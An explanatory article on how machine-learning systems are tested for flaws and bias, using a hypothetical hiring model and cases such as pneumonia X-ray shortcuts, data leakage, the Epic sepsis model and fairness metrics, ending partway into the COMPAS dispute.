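# Testing machine-learning systems for flawed models and bias

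## What is tested when a machine-learning system is tested

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and police forces to match faces. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines testing them as any activity that aims to detect differences between how a system behaves and how it ought to behave. Testing other software has the same aim, but somebody has usually at least tried to write down how that software ought to behave, which is rarely done for a learned rule. A machine-learning system can therefore reject the wrong people for years without producing an error message.

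### One application through the pipeline

An imaginary employer gets several thousand applications a year and wants a model to choose whom to interview. For 4,000 people it hired over the past decade, it has each person's application and the rating, "good" or "not good", that their manager gave them after the first year. This rating is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The employer wants to know who will do the job well, and it uses the managers' ratings as a stand-in because they are what it has on file.

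Next, somebody has to turn the applications into features, which are measurable attributes a computer can do arithmetic on, such as years of experience or number of previous jobs. This step takes judgement. When an applicant has left the dates of a job blank, for example, somebody has to decide whether the preparation script fills in a value, perhaps the average, or drops the applicant. Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, the course text for an international software-testing qualification, note that preparing data typically takes much more effort than choosing and building the model.

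The developers then split the 4,000 records into three parts. Most of them form the training set. A learning algorithm goes through it repeatedly, adjusting the numbers inside the model until its predictions stop getting much closer to the labels. The developers use a smaller part, the validation set, to compare versions of the model and change their settings. They keep the remaining records, say 800, out of both steps and use them as the test set, to estimate how well the model will do on new cases.

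Now Ana applies. The same preparation script turns her application into features, and the model turns those features into a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The employer has set a threshold of 0.60 and interviews everyone at or above it, so Ana gets an interview. The pipeline is the whole chain, from collecting the old records through labelling, preparing, training and scoring to the decision about Ana. A tester who examines only the model leaves the other steps that led to that decision untested.

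### The test oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a software test into four parts: an input, the program, its output, and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns "false" for 1900, any tester can check the answer against this rule.

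Ana's score is not based on such a rule. If the employer could write down what makes a good hire, a programmer would code it, and the system would not need to learn from ten years of records. Zhang and colleagues repeat an old remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would write programs of this kind if people already had the right answers. Testers call this lack of known right answers the test oracle problem. Ordinary software has it too, but Dussa-Zieger and colleagues give reasons why the problem is worse in machine learning. Requirements are often incomplete or missing because developers are still exploring what the system can do. The right answer may also be a matter of opinion, and the experts whom testers consult can be wrong or disagree, as two experienced recruiters easily could about Ana.

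In practice, developers use the label as the oracle. They run the model on the 800 test records and compare each decision with the manager's rating. If 656 agree, the accuracy is 82%. This figure is useful, but its meaning depends on the basis for the ratings. Mughal and Bilal, writing about oracles supplied by large language models, propose asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. Here one would cite a manager's opinion from some years ago. They also describe oracles that take a program's existing code as the authority, which catch later changes but miss bugs already in it. Labels that record past judgements have much the same weakness. They can show that the model departs from what managers used to think, but if the managers underrated certain people, a model that underrates the same people scores perfectly on them.

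*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of a benchmark for AI agents, points out that every test run uses the oracle but none tests it, so running more tests does not expose the oracle's faults. A new applicant has no label yet, not even a doubtful one. The employer will get a rating for Ana only if it hires her, and then only after a year or so.

The 144 disagreements are harder to interpret than a wrong answer from a leap-year function, which is a failure that somebody has to fix. A single wrong answer from the hiring model might be a symptom of a flaw, or it might just be the ordinary error in predicting people. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues therefore want test suites large enough for statistical conclusions, and pass marks of the form "accuracy of 95%". The tester Peter Varhol writes in *Testing for bias in your AI software* that in many cases the most a tester can expect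 is "a probability of a reasonable result". Some checks don't need a right answer, such as comparing the scores of two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but they are narrower and don't show whether a score of 0.62 was correct.

### Bugs, flawed models and biased results

A bug, in the narrow sense, is code that does not do what its author meant. Suppose the preparation script in the hiring pipeline reads 03/11 as 11 March where applicants meant 3 November, and so miscounts their experience. A similar mistake in a payroll program would sooner or later produce a visibly wrong payslip. In the hiring pipeline, it may only make one feature less accurate. Training still runs, and the model reaches 82% accuracy instead of 84%, but nobody had expected 84%, so the loss doesn't reveal the bug. Zhang and colleagues observe that low accuracy typically results from a combination of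 the data, the learning program and the underlying software library, so even a tester who suspects a fault may struggle to locate it.

A model is flawed when the rule it learned in training is wrong, even though every line of code does what its author meant. For example, the office with the most generous managers might store its applications as PDF files, and the file type might be included among the features. The model could then learn to favor applications stored as PDFs. This would even improve its results on the test set, because the test records come from the same filing system. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues warn that neural networks, models made of layers of simple connected units, can pick up accidental correlations of this kind and be right for the wrong reasons.

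Bias in a system's results concerns who gets the bad decisions. A bug or a flawed model can cause it, but it can also occur without either. If managers gave women lower ratings than men for the same work, a model that predicts those ratings accurately will reproduce the gap among new applicants, even if its code has no bugs.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool had a flawed model and produced biased results, and neither of the two accounts below mentions a coding error. According to *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020), engineers trained it on résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by white men, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and those of women who had attended women's colleges. Varhol says instead that the training data were the résumés of existing staff, and adds that Amazon never managed to fix the problem.

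The literature does not use the word "bug" consistently. Zhang and colleagues define an "ML bug" to include faults in data as well as code. Varhol reserves "bug" for an identifiable, measurable error that a code change can typically fix. Varhol's narrower definition seems more helpful to a tester because it separates faults a programmer can repair quickly from those that need new labels, new data or a decision by someone in charge of hiring.

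### What "bias" means

In statistics, bias is error that tends in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US standards agency NIST, contrasts it with random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. If the hiring model scores every applicant 0.05 too low, it is biased in this sense. An employer that interviewed the fifty highest scorers would never notice, because the ranking would stay the same.

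In public debate, "bias" usually means that one group fares worse than another. The glossary in Dussa-Zieger and colleagues' syllabus, adapting an international standard, defines it as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. When a tester measures such a difference, for example interviews for 20% of women and 30% of men, the result is a disparity. The measurement alone does not show whether the disparity is unfair. The syllabus does not keep this distinction consistently, because its chapter on testing for bias defines bias as *unfair* differences in treatment. Schwartz and colleagues report that US courts and regulators have no uniform way of measuring impermissible bias across lending, housing and employment.

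A model can have no statistical bias overall and still produce a disparity between groups. If a pool has equal numbers of men and women, and a model scores every woman 0.05 too low and every man 0.05 too high, the errors average out to zero. Someone who looked only at that average would report an unbiased model, even though the women just under the threshold would have reached it with accurate scores.

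Psychologists use "bias" for a habit of thought that leads people astray, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits what one already believes. Varhol (2019) warned a software-testing conference that data people gather through surveys, observations or estimates can carry such habits into a model. For example, a manager who expected little of a new employee may well have given that employee low ratings. TechTarget's *Reduce these forms of AI bias from devs and testers* describes a bias among testers called congruence bias, in which a tester checks that a function does what it should but neglects to check that it does nothing it shouldn't. In the hiring case, a tester might confirm that strong applications score well but never try a strong application with a three-year gap in it.

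These meanings get confused even in writing for specialists. Varhol's article defines "cognitive bias", its stated subject, as a systematic skew in processing that yields results at odds with reality, which is the statistical meaning of "bias" rather than the psychological one. Hoiem's university lecture, *Data Bias and Fair ML*, lists another use of the word, for a model too simple to capture the pattern in its data. Inside a neural network, a "bias" is one of the adjustable numbers in each unit and has no connection to fairness.

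### A biased rule in ordinary code

Louise Selby, a paediatrician, could not get into the women's changing room at her gym, a Cambridge branch of the British chain Pure Gym. Leisure Opportunities' *Pure Gym CEO* reported that the chain's computer system treated every member with the title "Dr" as male. The chief executive, Humphrey Cobbold, called it a software glitch and declined to name the supplier. Varhol, who places the incident in London, says the software team had hard-coded the title to mean a man.

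So a program can be biased without any training data. The published accounts don't establish whether the code that locked Selby out had a bug in the narrow sense. The programmer may have believed that doctors are men, in which case the code worked as intended and the belief was at fault, or a wrong default may have slipped in, which would be a bug.

The gym's fault is easier to find than a learned one, mostly because an oracle exists. Selby knows which changing room she is entitled to use, and the gym could have asked her. A hard-coded rule is also in a definite place in the code, where a reviewer will find it by searching for "Dr". The rule behaves the same way every time, so a test with one woman doctor reveals the fault for all women doctors. A developer can then change the rule and run the test again.

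A trained hiring model can contain the same association between "Dr" and men. It might have learned this from old records in which most of the doctors were men, but no line in the model would read "Dr means male". The association would be spread over many numbers (Dussa-Zieger and colleagues mention models with billions of them), and it might lower women doctors' scores slightly in some applications and not in others. One rejection would not prove bias, because the woman might have been the weaker candidate, so a tester would need to compare many cases. Fixing the model could require new data and retraining, which Varhol considers almost equivalent to starting from scratch.

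Even a fault that is easier to find can be missed before release. A customer found the one in the gym's software after it had gone into use at a chain with 92 sites and more than 200,000 female members. Apparently nobody had run a test with a woman doctor, though one would have been enough to reveal the fault.

### Varhol's three sources, and what they leave out

Varhol's article, from about 2021, is an early attempt to tell working testers where bias in machine-learning systems comes from. It sorts bias into three categories. Latent bias arises when a system links things that do not belong together. Varhol's example is education and income, which may rise together only because some other factor, such as intelligence, drives income. Data selection bias arises when the data do not represent the problem well, either because the team collected the wrong sample or because the world has changed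 since. Interaction bias arises when a system in use keeps learning from the people or systems around it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because it had become racist and sexist after learning from Twitter users, many of them malicious.

The list was widely used. Quartz's *Google explains how artificial intelligence becomes biased against women and minorities* describes a Google video that has the same three headings and illustrates latent bias with a system that associates "doctor" with men. The list is a decent start for a tester new to the subject, since it at least directs attention to the training data, which a conventional test plan might skip.

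But all three sources are problems with the data. Varhol says that "Bias comes from your data." Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same argument in 2020, after an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, responds with a case that involves no machine learning. Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran late in hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks after everyone else. The list of names was accurate and correctly sorted, so the boards could not have removed the bias by repairing the data.

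Stinson concludes that bias can enter at any stage of the work, from the choice of problem to the way people use the result. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) identifies six sources of harm along the pipeline. Several do not clearly fit Varhol's list: fitting one model to populations that differ, evaluating it on data that do not represent its users, and using it for something it does not suit. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues tell testers to look for both data bias and "algorithmic bias", and give the decision threshold in a loan system as an example of the latter.

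Data may still be a major cause. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* holds that unfairness is much more likely in the data than in the algorithm. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) treats both biased data and biased programmers as likely contributors, and uses a field experiment to measure the share of each. Varhol also tells testers to learn the design decisions behind an application and warns of models that fit their training data too closely, but design decisions do not appear on the list of sources.

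The omission has practical consequences for Ana. Even if the employer's records are perfectly representative, a developer still has to choose how the script fills in her missing dates, which of several equally accurate models to deploy, and where to set the threshold. If the developer raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65, Ana loses her interview even though the training data hasn't changed.

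## How a flawed model passes its accuracy test

The hiring model's 82% accuracy is an estimate of how well it will do on next year's applicants. The estimate is good only if those applicants resemble the people in the test set and no information from the test set reached the model during development. When either condition fails, a model can score well and still do badly in use. A coding mistake can also make a model worse without lowering its score enough for anyone to investigate.

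### Shortcuts

A learning algorithm uses anything that predicts the label, whether or not it relates to what people care about. Researchers call a rule that relies on an irrelevant cue a "shortcut." The hiring model's preference for PDF files was a shortcut that raised its score on its own test set.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than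 chance, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the training images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH, so a network could score much higher just by identifying which hospital an image came from. To measure the effect of this cue alone, Zech and colleagues ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient without using the images and got an AUC of 0.861. The figure is so high because, at those rates of disease, nearly three-quarters of the pairs that AUC compares consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. The cue is useless within a single hospital, where the same network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

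A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most other regions of the image would have identified the hospital nearly as well. A network could also distinguish images from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

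This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the shortcut, so the researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each set. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals' data and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, which made the shortcut stronger, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

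Testing on data from another site is therefore the standard check, though it has limits. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its score of 0.815 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Testing at a new site also reveals a shortcut only if the cue is missing there. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube that shows up on the X-ray. A network that learned to find tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. To catch that, a tester would have to collect images of collapsed lungs without tubes. An employer with no second site can at least calculate the score separately for each office or file type and see whether it drops as it did within each hospital.

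### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is developed using information it will not have in use. Suppose the employer's records include each person's first-year bonus. A model could predict the manager's rating very well from the bonus, including on the test set, but Ana does not have a first-year bonus yet. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

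Leakage can come from records as well as features. If someone applied twice, with one application in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can score well on the test application because it memorized the training one.

Developers can also leak test information by using test scores to choose between models. Suppose they build ten versions of the hiring model, each with a true accuracy of about 80% on new applicants. With 800 test records, chance typically moves each version's score up or down by about 1.4 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 800)). The highest of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so developers who pick the top-scoring version will report an accuracy of about 82% instead of 80%. In practice the overestimate would be smaller, because versions tested on the same records tend to make the same mistakes.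 Choosing by the validation score instead avoids the problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 papers affected by leakage. In May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields. They also examined 12 papers on predicting civil war, all with published code and data. Only the four papers with leakage reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of these papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

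Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tried to measure which kinds of leakage do the most damage, since a count of affected papers does not show this. Roth ran the same workflow on each of 2,047 datasets with and without a single deliberate leak. Features such as age and salary come in different units, so a preparation script often rescales them, typically by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its spread. Strictly, the script should compute these two numbers from the training records alone, and textbooks often warn about the leak that occurs when it doesn't. Roth found that computing them from all the records, before the split, changed AUC by 0.000 on average. The typical dataset had about 1,900 records, and at that size, including the test records hardly changes a feature's average.

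Other leaks mattered more:

| Deliberate leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling features before the split | 0.000 |
| Stopping training when the test score looks best | 0.008 |
| Replacing a category with its average label, test records included | 0.021 |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time (14 datasets) | 0.023 |
| Choosing the best of ten versions by test score | 0.040 |

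Copying test records into the training data could do even more harm, with rises above 0.07 in the most extreme settings. The effect was largest for decision trees without limits on their growth, which can memorize individual records.

The 0.040 for choosing among versions is probably too high as a measure of leakage, because Roth compared the winner with a version picked at random, and the winner is sometimes a better model. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to luck at the typical dataset size and about 8% at 100,000 records. The 90% depends on an experiment in which developers retrain a model with ten random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and report the best result. Doing this added 0.045 in one of Roth's experiments, but in another it added only 0.016 for one learning method and nothing for logistic regression. If the lower figures are more accurate, luck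 accounts for less than 90% of the gain.

Roth's results narrow, but do not overturn, Kapoor and Narayanan's warning against preparing training and test data together. Rescaling seems harmless on ordinary tables. Roth classes imputation, or filling in missing values, as harmless too, but did not test it, and imputing the training and test data together invalidated one of the civil-war papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against oversampling, or duplicating records of the rarer outcome, before the split. In Roth's data this added 0.069 at 2,000 records. A preparation step seems to become dangerous when it carries labels or whole records across the split. Roth used fairly clean benchmark tables and did not study features like the first-year bonus, which may well be the greater risk for an employer working from its own files.

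Large language models have a similar problem, called contamination. Their training text comes largely from the web, which also contains the questions and answers of public benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. Roth's experiments with copied records involve the same mechanism, but they used tables and don't estimate the effect for text.

To find leakage, a tester has to ask where and when each piece of data originated. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a list of 21 questions for this and report that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. For the hiring model, a tester would record when each feature becomes known, look for people who appear in both the training and test sets, and train on earlier years and test on later ones. The developers would use the test set only once, after choosing their model.

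### Changed conditions

A model without shortcuts or leaks can still do badly if the people it is used on differ from those in its training data. The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

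Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalizations, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

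Differences between the patients explain only part of this gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who prescribe them often suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by predicting what staff had noticed.

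Later studies separate the two causes better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the first version of the model at four US health systems using one definition of sepsis. Its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the model and the definition were the same at every site, most of that variation must come from differences in the patients and in how each hospital works. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses.

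Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different learning method and the option of training it further on each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, and it beat the first version at all of them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and scored the same predictions against three accepted definitions of sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

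| Version | Who tested it, and where | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Mass General Brigham, three definitions, 2024 | 0.85–0.94 |

The second version is clearly better, but it still raises many false alarms. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than expected. Wong and colleagues also tested the model while staff were seeing its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would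 make the model look more accurate than it is. But they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently. It scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for more than five months, and no clinician saw the results. A silent trial on current patients is probably the best check for changed conditions, although it takes time and the hospital has to decide beforehand what counts as sepsis. Epic told Wong and colleagues that as of August 2025, 95 organizations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first, which had performed badly.

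Conditions can also change over time at a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a model for recognizing COVID-19 on chest X-rays. It scored 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022. Dutta and colleagues saw no such decline, but their trial was much shorter.

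### Silent faults in the code

Ordinary programming mistakes are the remaining cause of misleading scores. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova et al., 2019) catalogues 92 types of mistake that developers make when they build neural networks. The largest category concerns training. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), Humbatova and colleagues read 1,059 posts and bug reports from two programming sites and interviewed 20 developers, then checked the catalogue with another 21. One developer described a "silent bug" in a program that kept running: "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

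A wrong loss function is a typical example. The loss function turns a model's errors into a single number that training is meant to reduce. Suppose an employer wants rejecting a good worker to count three times as heavily as hiring a poor one, but the programmer puts the extra weight on hiring a poor one. With the intended weights, a well-trained model would give a score of 0.60 or more to anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of a good rating. With the weights swapped, an applicant would need a chance of about 82% to get the same score. The program would still run, and the loss would fall during training as expected. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it might hardly differ between the two versions, even though the swapped one rejects many more people.

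Mistakes in preparing the data can be just as hard to notice. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (2024) distinguishes steps that developers left out from steps they carried out wrongly. Omitted steps are more common. Researchers have no systematic way of planting wrong steps in a program to see their effects, so these are harder to study.

More recent work suggests that such faults often occur together. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) lists real faulty programs and the faults in each. One, built on Titanic passenger records, had the wrong loss function and the wrong activation function, the formula that determines each unit's output. Another, for recognizing handwritten digits, had those two faults plus an unsuitable learning rate and number of training rounds. A developer who fixed only one of the four might see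 the accuracy rise and conclude that the problem was solved. Lists like this one contain only faults that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how many go undetected.

Testers can check for these faults directly because they can work out the correct output, whereas nobody can say what Ana's score should be. A tester can check the loss function by making up three applicants, calculating the loss by hand and comparing it with the program's result. Someone can check the preparation script by following a few applications through it and making sure that 3 November has not turned into 11 March. These are conventional software tests, and they are easy to skip when the model already has a respectable accuracy.

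### Why a good score calls for more testing

An accuracy test is much less independent of the program than the leap-year rule was. The hiring model's test records came from the same filing system as its training records, contain ratings by the same managers and went through the same preparation script. A fault in anything the two sets share affects both, so the accuracy score may not reveal it.

Adding more test records of the same kind does not expose the flaw. Zech and colleagues had 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, and a model that relied on a shortcut still scored well on them. They found the shortcut by testing on images from another source and by changing the mix of patients. The other faults also became apparent when someone changed what the training and test data shared, for example by removing a leaked feature or using a different definition of sepsis.

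Even without any of these faults, a score can be less certain than it appears. Developers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, test on each part in turn after training on the other four, and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the five results. Roth compared such intervals with each model's score on a large set of records held back from the start, and found that only 55% of the intervals contained that score. The five results vary less than they should because the models share most of their training data.

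A learned model may need new tests even when nobody has changed it, because its performance depends on the people it is applied to. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing after release as well as before, since test data usually don't fully represent future data. The sepsis results suggest that each hospital needs its own test, and the employer should repeat its test if it starts hiring in another country or for another kind of job. It should also look beyond overall accuracy, because two models that are both 82% accurate can disagree about Ana, and each model's 144 mistakes could be spread evenly over the applicants or fall mostly on one group.

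## Measuring whether a system treats groups differently

Suppose that 500 of the hiring model's 800 test records belong to men and 300 to women. A tester can sort each group by the manager's rating and the model's decision:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated good, model selects | 210 | 84 |
| Rated good, model rejects | 40 | 36 |
| Rated not good, model selects | 50 | 18 |
| Rated not good, model rejects | 200 | 162 |

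The model agrees with the managers about 410 men and 246 women, which is 82% of each group, so comparing accuracy alone would show no disparity. But the model selects 52% of the men and 34% of the women, and among people with good ratings it rejects 16% of the men and 30% of the women.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favorable decision:

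selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

For men this is 260 ÷ 500, or 52%, and for women 102 ÷ 300, or 34%. Testers compare the rates by subtracting or dividing:

demographic parity difference = 52% − 34% = 18 percentage points

impact ratio = 34% ÷ 52% = 0.65

A system has demographic parity, also called statistical parity, when the difference is zero. The four-fifths rule, from US guidelines issued in 1978, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The hiring model fails this test, but the employer may not have broken the law, because the guidelines let an employer defend a selection method by showing that it relates to the job.

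Subtracting two groups' selection rates can give quite a different impression from dividing them. If an employer interviews 3% of men and 2% of women, the difference is one percentage point, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67. If it interviews 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio is 0.98, even though it rejects women twice as often.

Selection rates don't depend on the label, so the employer can calculate them as soon as the model has scored this year's applicants. They can reveal a gap that the model learned from managers who underrated women. However, they don't show who would do the job well. An employer that chose the best men and picked the same proportion of women at random would have perfect demographic parity.

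The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the change was projected to take effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers would still face liability for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. The ratio would remain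 a useful measurement even without legal force.

### Error rates and calibration

Other measures compare the model's decisions with the label. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a good rating whom the model selects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without one whom it selects anyway:

TPR = selected and rated good ÷ all rated good

FPR = selected and rated not good ÷ all rated not good

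The hiring model's true positive rate is 84% (210 ÷ 250) for men and 70% (84 ÷ 120) for women, so it rejects capable women more often than capable men. Its false positive rate is 20% for men and 10% for women, so it also accepts weaker men more often than weaker women.

*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, lists two standards that use these rates. Equalized odds requires both the TPR and the FPR to be equal across groups, while equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs. The hiring model fails both standards, though equal opportunity would not detect the extra chances the model gives weaker men.

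An employer might ask instead how reliable an invitation to interview is. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who have a good rating:

PPV = selected and rated good ÷ all selected

The PPV is 210 ÷ 260, or 81%, for men and 84 ÷ 102, or 82%, for women, so the model comes close to predictive parity, meaning equal PPV for each group. An employer that looked only at the people it had invited might conclude that the system treated men and women alike.

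Calibration applies the same idea to the score itself. A score is calibrated across groups if, at every value, the same share of each group has the good outcome. A stricter version also requires that share to match the score, so that 62% of people who score 0.62 get a good rating. In the hiring case, a calibration test would show if women who scored 0.55 did as well as men who scored 0.60. A single threshold of 0.60 would then hold women to a higher standard.

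*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the groups' scores may have different distributions above the threshold. For example, if half the selected men score 0.9 and half score 0.7, while all the selected women score 0.7, and the scores are calibrated, then 80% of the selected men will do well but only 70% of the selected women.

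True positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value and calibration are all calculated as if the labels were correct. When the labels are managers' judgments, equal error rates may show only that the model reproduces those judgments equally well for both sexes.

### Why the measures conflict

A developer might hope to satisfy all these standards at once, but simple arithmetic usually prevents it. A group's base rate, *p*, is the share of its members who have the outcome the model predicts. Chouldechova showed that, within any group,

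FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This follows from counting people. In a group of N, the model correctly selects TPR × p × N people. For each correct selection, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, since PPV is the share of selections that are correct. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong selections, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the FPR.

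Suppose a model has a PPV and TPR of 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people would do the job well. The model selects 400 of them and 100 of the 500 who would not, so its FPR is 0.20. In the second group, the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people would do the job well. The model selects 160 of them and 40 of the other 800, so its FPR is 0.05.

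Raising the second group's FPR to 0.20 to match the first group's, while keeping its TPR at 0.8, would lower its PPV to 0.5, because the model would have to select 160 unsuitable people alongside the 160 suitable ones. The model also fails demographic parity, since it selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. If it selected 500 people from each, at least 300 of the 500 in the second group would be unsuitable, because that group has only 200 suitable people.

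When base rates differ, a model with equal PPVs cannot also have equalized odds unless it never selects an unsuitable person or never selects a suitable one. Better data or a better algorithm can reduce the conflict by reducing the model's mistakes, but real models rarely come close to perfect. Chen and colleagues point out that different definitions of fairness can require different test oracles, so a system may pass under one definition and fail under another.

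### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold it to US courts, where judges could see the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they matched the scores to later criminal records and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". A positive prediction here is a "higher risk" label, which is bad for the person who receives it, unlike an invitation to interview.

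| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Did not reoffend but rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended but rated low risk (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk and reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

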